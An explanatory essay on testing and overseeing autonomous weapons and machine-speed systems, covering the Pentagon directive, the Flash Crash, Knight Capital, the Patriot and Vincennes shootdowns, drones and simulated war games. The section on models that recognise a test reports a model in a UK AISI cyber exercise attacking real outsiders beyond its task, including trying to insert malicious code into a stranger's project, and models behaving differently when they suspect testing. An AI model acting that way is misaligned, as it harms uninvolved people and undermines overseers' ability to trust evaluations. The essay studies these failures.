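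The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires two kinds of work before the armed forces use one. Verification and validation determine whether engineers built the system to its specification and whether the specification suits the job. Test and evaluation means trying the system, first during development and later in realistic operating conditions.

Together, these have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They also have to show that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. The directive gives no figure for "sufficient", but it makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

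A separate office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. The office doesn't develop or buy the weapons, so it has less reason to excuse their faults, although it belongs to the same department as the people who do. Soldiers can also play the enemy in exercises and try to fool the weapon. This finds weaknesses a scripted trial would miss, but the soldiers may not think of the tricks a real enemy would.

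The directive also requires officials to watch for changes that call for more testing. Senior officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what they approved. An enemy can therefore make a weapon's test results out of date even if the weapon's code stays the same.

How long all this should take became a political dispute in June 2026, after the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary in a letter what would protect soldiers and civilians if the new rules shortened testing and evaluation (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He was worried about friendly fire and sabotage. The United States depends on allies for bases and airspace, and might lose access to them if one of its weapons killed local civilians. An adversary would therefore have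 a reason to trick a hastily tested weapon into killing civilians.

The letter is a warning about what a rewrite might do, not evidence that anyone had cut a test. There is also a good case for moving faster. The White House memorandum's aim, as Gallego quoted it, is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some barriers probably are unnecessary. If the enemy changes its methods every few months, a weapon that spends three years in testing may be obsolete by the time it is ready. Soldiers may also die while waiting for a weapon that would have protected them. Using a few weapons in a real conflict can reveal things that no test range will. But this supports starting with small numbers and tight limits more than skipping tests.

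### Models that recognise a test

Gallego's letter also quotes the memorandum's aim to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies". Some of these are general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. These models are harder to test because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Machines have behaved differently under test before. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over, a fraud that American regulators made public in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour into the software deliberately, but an AI model can pick up something similar in training without anyone intending it.

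A related case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Internet access was on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. UK AISI investigated and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

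The institute's researchers then recreated the worst run in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model continued the attack in every run they observed. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. Interviewing the model alone would have misled an examiner about how it would act.

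The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while newer Claude models did so in 1 percent or fewer. However, the newer models' written reasoning referred much more often to the possibility that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, which came up in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

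Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fake. It might have been more careful if it had thought the situation was real. The researchers also had to rely on written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect what drives the models' behaviour.

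More tests of the same kind won't solve this. If a model can tell tests from real use, a million clean trials show only that it rarely fails in tests, and the 3/n rule gives no upper bound on its failure rate elsewhere. Testers need trials that the model can't recognise as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported some success in April with a set-up that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. That result applies to those models and that set-up, so testers would have to recheck it for each new model.

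Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that a system can pass short tests and still become unsafe over long interactions, as misleading information builds up in its memory. They also warn that a system that behaves well under one kind of oversight may not behave well under another, with different tools, incentives or monitoring. Their article draws on other people's experiments and doesn't measure how often these failures happen in practice.

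None of this shows that a taxi's driving software or a Phalanx recognises when it is being tested. The UK institute studied only hacking exercises, and its researchers don't claim that their findings apply to other tasks. The problem becomes relevant to weapons if armies let general-purpose models choose targets or advise the people who do.

### What formal proof can establish

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program will always meet a written specification. Tests sample the situations a machine might face, but a proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, however rare. A computer can check each step of the proof. When engineers change the program, they have to update the proof, but they don't have to wait for another 275 million miles of driving.

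For example, engineers might want to prove that a car never goes too fast to stop for a stationary obstacle. If the car travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows down at rate b, its stopping distance is:

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

A self-driving car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, needs about 19 metres to stop. Engineers could prove that the software always keeps the car slow enough to stop within the distance its sensors can see. But on ice, braking might fall to 1.5 metres per second squared, and the car would need 78 metres. The proof would still be correct, but one of its assumptions would be false and the car could crash. The same would happen if the sensors missed an obstacle.

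Proving that a machine has good judgement is much harder, because the specification would have to define good judgement mathematically. For some image-recognition networks, researchers can prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change the network's answer. But they can't prove that the network recognises every enemy soldier, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what an enemy soldier looks like. A surrendering soldier may differ from a fighting one only in the position of their hands.

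Proof is therefore more useful for authority limits, which are built-in bounds on what a machine can do. Engineers could prove that a drone's software never releases a weapon when its navigation system places it outside a certain area. This would hold however badly the drone chose its targets, and even if its target-recognition software behaved differently in use than in tests. But the proof would depend on the navigation system being right, and an enemy who sent the drone false satellite signals could still make it attack the wrong town.

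## How does speed remove the chance to intervene?

Tests and proofs can't rule out every bad decision before a machine goes into service, so people also want to be able to stop it while it is acting. The intervention window is the time they have to do this, from the first sign of a wrong action until nobody can stop it.

Five things have to happen within that window. Suppose an automatic gun on a ship starts tracking a friendly helicopter and will open fire six seconds later. With invented times, the supervisor's attempt to stop it might go like this:

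| Step | What has to happen | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor sees that the gun is tracking something | 2 |
| Understand | The supervisor works out that it is a friendly helicopter | 4 |
| Decide | The supervisor chooses to stop the gun | 1 |
| Transmit | The supervisor presses the button and the signal reaches the gun | 0.5 |
| Take effect | The gun stops | 0.5 |

The steps take eight seconds in total, so the supervisor is two seconds late even though no step was slow. Engineers could cut the last two steps to almost nothing, and the supervisor would still be a second late. Understanding takes most of the time and is the hardest step to shorten. If a new version of the gun opens fire after three seconds instead of six, the supervisor still needs the same four seconds to recognise a helicopter.

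### How much harm fits into the delay

When people miss the first wrong action, they can still prevent later ones. The harm done in the meantime is roughly:

harm before stopping = actions per second × seconds to stop × harm per action

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, calls this quantity "damage potential" in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

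A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) covers 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds its driver takes to react. With a computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds, the car covers only 6 metres before braking, so in this case the machine's speed makes driving safer.

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 37 seconds. The crew can't spend all of that time deciding whether to fire, because their interceptor needs time to reach the missile. If they want to hit it 5 kilometres from the ship, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, they must launch within about 24 seconds of detecting it. Any check on the decision to fire has to fit into those 24 seconds, along with identifying the missile and aiming.

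A weapon that fires every two seconds and takes ten seconds to stop will fire five times after it starts to malfunction. A hundred linked weapons with the same fault will fire 500 times.

The person's role affects the delay more than anything else. With a human in the loop, as Scharre explains, a fault shouldn't get past the first request for approval if the person spots it. With a human on the loop, the delay is the time the five steps take, which allows the 500 shots. With nobody able to intervene, the weapons keep firing until they run out of ammunition, which means 2,000 shots if each carries 20 rounds.

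The formula treats every wrong action as equally harmful, but the first missile fired across a tense border might do more harm than the next hundred.

### The Flash Crash

Stock markets provide the best-documented cases of machines acting too fast for their supervisors to keep up, because exchanges record every trade and its time. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, in what is now called the Flash Crash. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

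The market was already falling that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company left the selling to a program, which was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

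Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. They traded 27,000 in about 14 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few people wanted to buy. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

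At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculated that the E-mini fell 5.1 percent in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4 percent in the 23 minutes after it.

The price recovered after the pause even though the original seller's program kept selling until 2:51. A single recovery could still be a coincidence, since low prices attract buyers anyway, but the share market, which had no such safeguard, offers a comparison. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told Congress that the two markets fell almost in step until the pause, when the E-mini stopped falling and shares continued down. The company had an interest in praising its own product, but the regulators' timeline also shows the E-mini recovering first.

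Some individual shares did much worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to find out why a market is collapsing. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders, but many of those traders were computers. A machine provided the check that worked, by following a rule that people had written beforehand, when they had time to think.

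Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. These traders' computers took the last few contracts available at each price ahead of slower traders, which pushed the price to the next level. This makes little difference on a calm day, but in a falling market it speeds up the fall, and the traders who would normally buy become less willing to. The researchers recommended more short pauses in trading, with an orderly auction to restart it, rather than taxes or fees on fast trading.

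### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software error caused Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how it happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the code that signaled to this function when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the old function's on-switch for something else, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened, orders reaching that server activated the old function,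 which kept buying and selling because it no longer received the signal that an order was complete.

It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, making about 1,480 trades a second for 45 minutes and losing an average of $115 on each. No single trade would have mattered much. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic stop after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

Knight had much longer than 45 minutes to intervene. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. The market didn't open until 9:30, but the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.

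After the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a huge position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly work out where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't have.

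The firm also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Wiener had described much the same predicament in 1960, using the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. Wiener wrote that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

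Speed explains only part of Knight's loss. People had more than two hours to prevent or limit it, and a second technician checking the installation might have prevented it altogether. But speed made ordinary carelessness ruinous, because the system turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in one morning, which a human clerk who misread the same orders could not have done.

### Why armies have no circuit breaker

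A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. The SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes the American system. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and at 20 percent the market closes for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

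Single shares have their own circuit breaker. The exchanges don't allow trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Regulators introduced this after the Flash Crash, when the market-wide breakers didn't trigger because they then required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by only about 9 percent.

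South Korea's stock market circuit breakers halt trading for 20 minutes after a fall of 8 percent and again at 15 percent, and close the market at 20 percent. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes a milder measure, called a sidecar, which restricts only trading by computer programs. On 28 July, the exchange used sidecars first and then the full breaker. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that the market fell 8 percent again the next day, and the exchange halted it for the eighth time that year. Investors had lost confidence in technology shares, and a 20-minute break didn't restore it. A circuit breaker can stop a fall that feeds on itself, as in 2010, but not one that happens because investors have decided to sell.

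Circuit breakers work because every trade must go through an exchange. The exchange can stop everyone at once, so no trader loses out by pausing alone. The trigger is a number everyone can see. A needless halt costs some business but rarely does lasting damage, and the exchange can cancel the worst trades afterwards.

Opposing armies have no third party that controls both sides' missiles. An army that pauses alone may get hit, and nobody can undo the damage afterward. An enemy who learned what triggered the pause could also set it off before an attack. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the market's fail-safes, and he fears a "flash war", in which two sides' machines escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he found the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but didn't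 know how anyone would impose one.

An army can still build an automatic cutoff into its own weapons, for example by making them stop after a certain number of shots. This limits the damage from a malfunction but has no effect on the other side's weapons.

### Why armed forces accept the loss of control

Armed forces don't generally want weapons they can't stop. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers tend to favour keeping humans in the loop, out of a healthy scepticism about the technology. The pressure to take humans out of the loop comes from their opponents. Military planners describe fighting as a cycle of observing, making sense of what is happening, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before the other side has understood the situation. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its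 competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster.

A simple game captures the problem. Two armies each choose whether to keep people in the loop or automate, and higher scores are better. The scores are invented:

| | B keeps people in the loop | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in the loop | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A automates | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by automating, and the same is true for B. So both automate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if neither had. Each army can understand the danger and still automate. To avoid this, each would have to trust the other's promise not to automate, which is difficult when the difference may be a software setting that no inspector can see.

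Large attacks leave less time to judge each missile. In the earlier illustration, the crew had 24 seconds to deal with one missile. If four arrive together, one officer has six seconds for each, and if ten arrive, 2.4 seconds. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers, in which people needed about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation. More officers could share the work, but an attacker can also send more missiles.

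An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so that the "transmit" step never finishes. A drone that needs approval to attack then becomes useless, while one that can choose its own target carries on. ARI, which wants tighter limits on autonomous weapons, calls this the strongest military case for having them. It also points out that nobody can call back a jammed drone if it attacks the wrong thing.

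These pressures haven't yet taken people out of most fighting. Navies have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s, but Scharre told Rodriguez that navies had rarely used the automatic modes in combat. He also said that people still controlled most drones in Ukraine remotely, and he expects the shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades. Official thinking may be changing faster. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare "may require" completely autonomous systems.

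### Which decisions need the speed?

Automating may not give an army the advantage that the game above assumes. A machine that makes bad decisions quickly may shoot down friendly aircraft, waste missiles on decoys, or kill civilians and so lose the army its allies. In the example, each army gains one point by automating. If the machine's extra mistakes lose the army more than one point, keeping people in the loop becomes the better choice whatever the enemy does. One possible answer to Work's question is therefore to let competitors make their bad decisions. How well this works depends on how bad the decisions are and whether the slower side survives long enough to benefit.

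Whether speed removes the chance to intervene also depends on the task. Point defence, which means protecting a ship or a base against something already flying at it, takes place in seconds. The targets are mostly missiles and drones, and waiting can be fatal. Planned campaigns allow more time, because targets such as bridges and headquarters stay where they are and commanders list them days or weeks ahead. Suppose an air force has 1,000 fixed targets and wants a person to spend ten minutes checking each one. That is about 167 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people, which an air force with enough money for the missiles can probably afford. The school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed an estimated 120 children in 2026, stood beside a naval base. Both were fixed sites that would still have been there after another check.

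Many targets fall between these extremes. A mobile missile launcher may stop for ten minutes, fire and drive away, so an army that takes an hour to approve the strike will miss it. But a person needs far less than ten minutes to look at a picture and say yes or no. Scharre argues that for many uses a human can stay in the loop with little delay, because the person only has to authorise the target and the missile can steer itself. The same arrangement helps against jamming if the operator approves the target before the link fails and the drone is allowed to attack only that target.

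ARI wants Congress to require that people get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon can attack, with exemptions for time-critical defences and waivers for commanders who need them. It chose five seconds because the research it cites found that people's understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. That research doesn't show that five seconds is enough to tell a soldier from a farmer on a blurred screen, and five seconds would be far too short for a building on a target list. ARI presents the figure as a bare minimum, useful only alongside training and well-designed displays.

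## What can go wrong when weapons fire at machine speed?

Extra seconds help only if a person can use them to learn something new. In March 2003, the crew of an American missile battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That was twelve times the minimum ARI wants Congress to set, but they still shot down a British aircraft.

### Two aircraft lost to Patriot missiles

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where soldiers watch radar tracks on a screen. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, explains that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

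The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told its units not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an interception.

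The British inquiry into the 2003 shootdown, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructed what happened as the Tornado returned to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq:

1. The aircraft began its descent, and its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missile found around the world, rather than the ones Iraq might have.
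2. The battery sent an encrypted "friend or foe" signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.
3. A second, unencrypted code was in use on all coalition aircraft, but the battery didn't have it loaded.
4. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. Both airmen died instantly.

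The crew had followed their rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery lacked proper links to its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

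A minute is a long time to intervene by the standards of air defence. But almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the radar and computer that had made the mistake, so the crew's errors depended on the machine's. To check the target independently, they would have had to radio someone with another radar.

After this loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched them back to ready. On 2 April, interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired at once. The missile's own seeker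 found no ballistic missile and locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

Under pressure, the check that the commanders had added ended up triggering the launch. Once the launchers were ready, the only human decision left was whether to abort the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting it, which Hawley considered unfair.

### What the investigators concluded

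The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three broad failings. The friend-or-foe system worked very poorly, as training exercises had already shown. Air-defence systems didn't share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of fighting Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

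With those numbers, a machine can be very accurate and still do badly. Shooting down two aircraft in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005 percent per flight. Yet *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American batteries, two of them against friendly aircraft, or 18 percent. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate meant that a large share of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without a mistake to rule out an error rate that high.

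The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because none of the ballistic missiles caused any damage or deaths. That success matters when deciding how much to check the system. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley writes that the order took the batteries out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission.

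### The USS Vincennes

The opposite kind of failure happened in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, attributes the mistake to Aegis, the ship's radar and fire-control system, which it says identified the airliner as a fighter. But the US Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded from the ship's recorded data that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, and that the crew had misread the information.

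The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew expected an air attack. One operator reported a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport the Airbus had just left. Others called out that the Airbus was descending towards the ship while their own consoles showed it climbing. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. The large displays in front of him didn't show altitude, so he depended on what people told him.

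The inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to fit new information to what one already expects. This is plausible, though nobody can prove what the operators were thinking.

The crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust their machine's data, but the Patriot crew in Kuwait went wrong by trusting theirs. Telling people to trust machines more, or less, therefore can't prevent both mistakes. The Patriot crew needed information from outside their system, while the captain of the Vincennes might have benefited from a device that alerted him when his crew's reports contradicted the radar data.

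### Drones that find their own targets

Air-defence weapons mostly wait for something to approach them. Newer drones can search for targets on the ground, where there are more civilians and more objects they could mistake for targets. It is hard to establish how often these drones attack without a person choosing the target, because manufacturers may exaggerate to sell their products, armies keep their methods secret, and wreckage rarely shows whether a person or software made the choice.

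In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating convoys the year before. The panel wrote that the weapon could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that the drones were operating that way during the attack, or that they killed anyone while doing so, but many news stories took the attack as the first time a machine had decided to kill people. The manufacturer later said that an operator had to choose the target.

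The best-documented use of autonomy in Ukraine is in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. An operator picks a vehicle on the video feed, the software locks onto it, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if jamming cuts the link. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually flown ones. A person still selects the target, so under the Pentagon's definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon.

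The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, in more than 100 operations with small groups of drones. Soldiers chose the target area and approved the attack, and the drones coordinated which of them would strike and when. The timing matters because, for example, a civilian could walk into the area between the approval and the strike.

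Claims that drones choose their own targets are harder to confirm. Saker, another Ukrainian company, told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out attacks on a small scale without human involvement. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and published pictures of the computer found inside. The computer is powerful enough to make this possible, but that doesn't prove that the function worked or that the Russians relied on it in a given attack. Saker also has a reason to advertise its weapons, and Ukraine has a reason to emphasise how dangerous Russian ones are.

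On this evidence, software commonly guides drones onto targets that people have picked and sometimes decides when to strike. Attacks in which software also picked the target have probably happened, but they made up a small part of the fighting in 2025.

### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

The best-known case for letting machines make such decisions comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and later articles, he argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. Those laws require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

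Arkin pointed out that soldiers often break these rules because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot has no desire for revenge. It also doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed, even at the risk of being destroyed. It can combine information from many sensors quickly and need not interpret that information to fit expectations, which Arkin thought might have prevented mistakes like the one on the Vincennes. It could also record violations by the soldiers around it.

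Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software between the part of a robot that chooses actions and the part that carries them out. It would block lethal force unless it was established that no rule forbade the attack, that the robot's orders called for it, and that the expected harm to civilians was acceptable. He compared robots with real soldiers rather than perfect ones, but he didn't claim that anyone had built a robot good enough, and he supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet this standard.

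The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that the hard part comes before the governor does anything. As with formal proof, nobody can give the computer a usable definition of a civilian, and nobody knows how to program the judgement needed to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. In the Tornado case, the rules allowed the battery to fire on an anti-radiation missile, and the computer had labelled the aircraft as one. An ethical governor given the same label would have allowed the shot.

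Soldiers also have feelings that make them hold fire. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recalls in his book *Army of None* (2018) that he and his team were hiding on an Afghan mountainside when a girl of five or six walked around them with some goats. They realised she was reporting their position to Taliban fighters by radio. As he understood the law, her scouting made her a legitimate target, yet nobody on the team discussed shooting her. A machine that followed the law exactly might have fired. Its programmers could add a rule against shooting children, but only if they foresaw such a situation.

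The governor also offers no protection against a government that wants a massacre, which could switch it off in every robot at once.

Arkin is right that people die because of fear and expectation, and Sharkey's objection depends partly on the technology of the time. Machine vision has improved enormously since 2009. But much of the benefit Arkin describes doesn't require a machine that can start an attack. Software that can only block shots ordered by a person can still stop a frightened soldier from firing at a civilian, though blocking the wrong shot might get a soldier killed.

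### How a flash war might start

In all these cases, a machine or crew misjudged a target. But a "flash war", which Scharre named after the Flash Crash, could happen even if each side's machines did exactly what their designers intended.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Altmann and the political scientist Sauer, describes how a battle might start by accident. Suppose two hostile countries keep swarms of armed drones close to each other during a crisis. Each swarm's software must react within seconds, because the side that fires second may lose its swarm before it can respond. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a missile launch, and the swarm fires. The other swarm detects real shots and fires back, which seems to confirm the first swarm's false alarm. By the time officers on both sides see what is happening, the battle has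 begun, and each side's records may show that the other behaved aggressively.

Simple arithmetic shows what speed contributes. Suppose each side answers an attack with r times as much force as it has just received. After n replies, the force has changed by a factor of:

r^n

If each reply is 1.5 times as forceful as the last and takes two seconds, ten replies take 20 seconds and the force grows about 58-fold. In a minute it would grow almost 200,000-fold, so in practice both sides would run out of weapons before then. If people take half an hour over each reply, the tenth comes after five hours, which leaves the two governments time to telephone each other. But if each reply is only 0.8 times as forceful as the last, the force falls to about a tenth after ten replies, and the clash dies out however fast the machines are. Speed shortens the time available to stop an escalating conflict, but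 it doesn't make a conflict escalate by itself.

Nobody can calculate r in advance, because it depends on how two secret programs interact. Each army can test its swarm against a guess about the enemy's, but neither will share the code the other would need for a proper test.

Something very similar happened in 2011 to the price of a biology textbook on Amazon. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times a competitor's, while the competitor's program set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each round of adjustments therefore raised the prices by about 27 percent, and they passed $23 million before anyone noticed. Neither rule was absurd on its own. A person corrected the prices, and no harm was done.

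Observations support several parts of this story. Programs that react to each other can push each other to extremes, as they did with the textbook and in the Flash Crash. Automated weapons sometimes fire at things that aren't there, as Patriot did with the false missile. Nobody has observed two countries' automated weapons escalating a battle against their leaders' wishes, so that part remains a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

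The closest evidence comes from exercises. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game in which human experts commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. One game with invented forces is weak evidence about real armies, but it shows that informed people can escalate a conflict this way without meaning to.

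Real accidents have also ended peacefully when people had time to think. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile, without a warhead, into Pakistan. Pakistan tracked it, protested and did not retaliate. If Pakistan had automated its reply, the outcome would have depended on what its programmers had assumed about a single incoming missile.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, is more cautious about predicting instability. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), he argued that fear of losing a very fast war could tempt governments to strike first or automate too early. But commanders also dislike weapons they can't rely on, and the danger depends on how militaries use the weapons. A swarm with permission to attack enemy airfields is far more dangerous than a gun that shoots down missiles near a ship, which is unlikely to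 start a war by itself.

### War games played by language models

Software might also escalate a conflict through its advice. Researchers have tested this by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which five models each played all eight invented countries in a simulated world. Over 14 turns, they chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models showed statistically significant escalation early on. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most models occasionally made a violent or nuclear attack.

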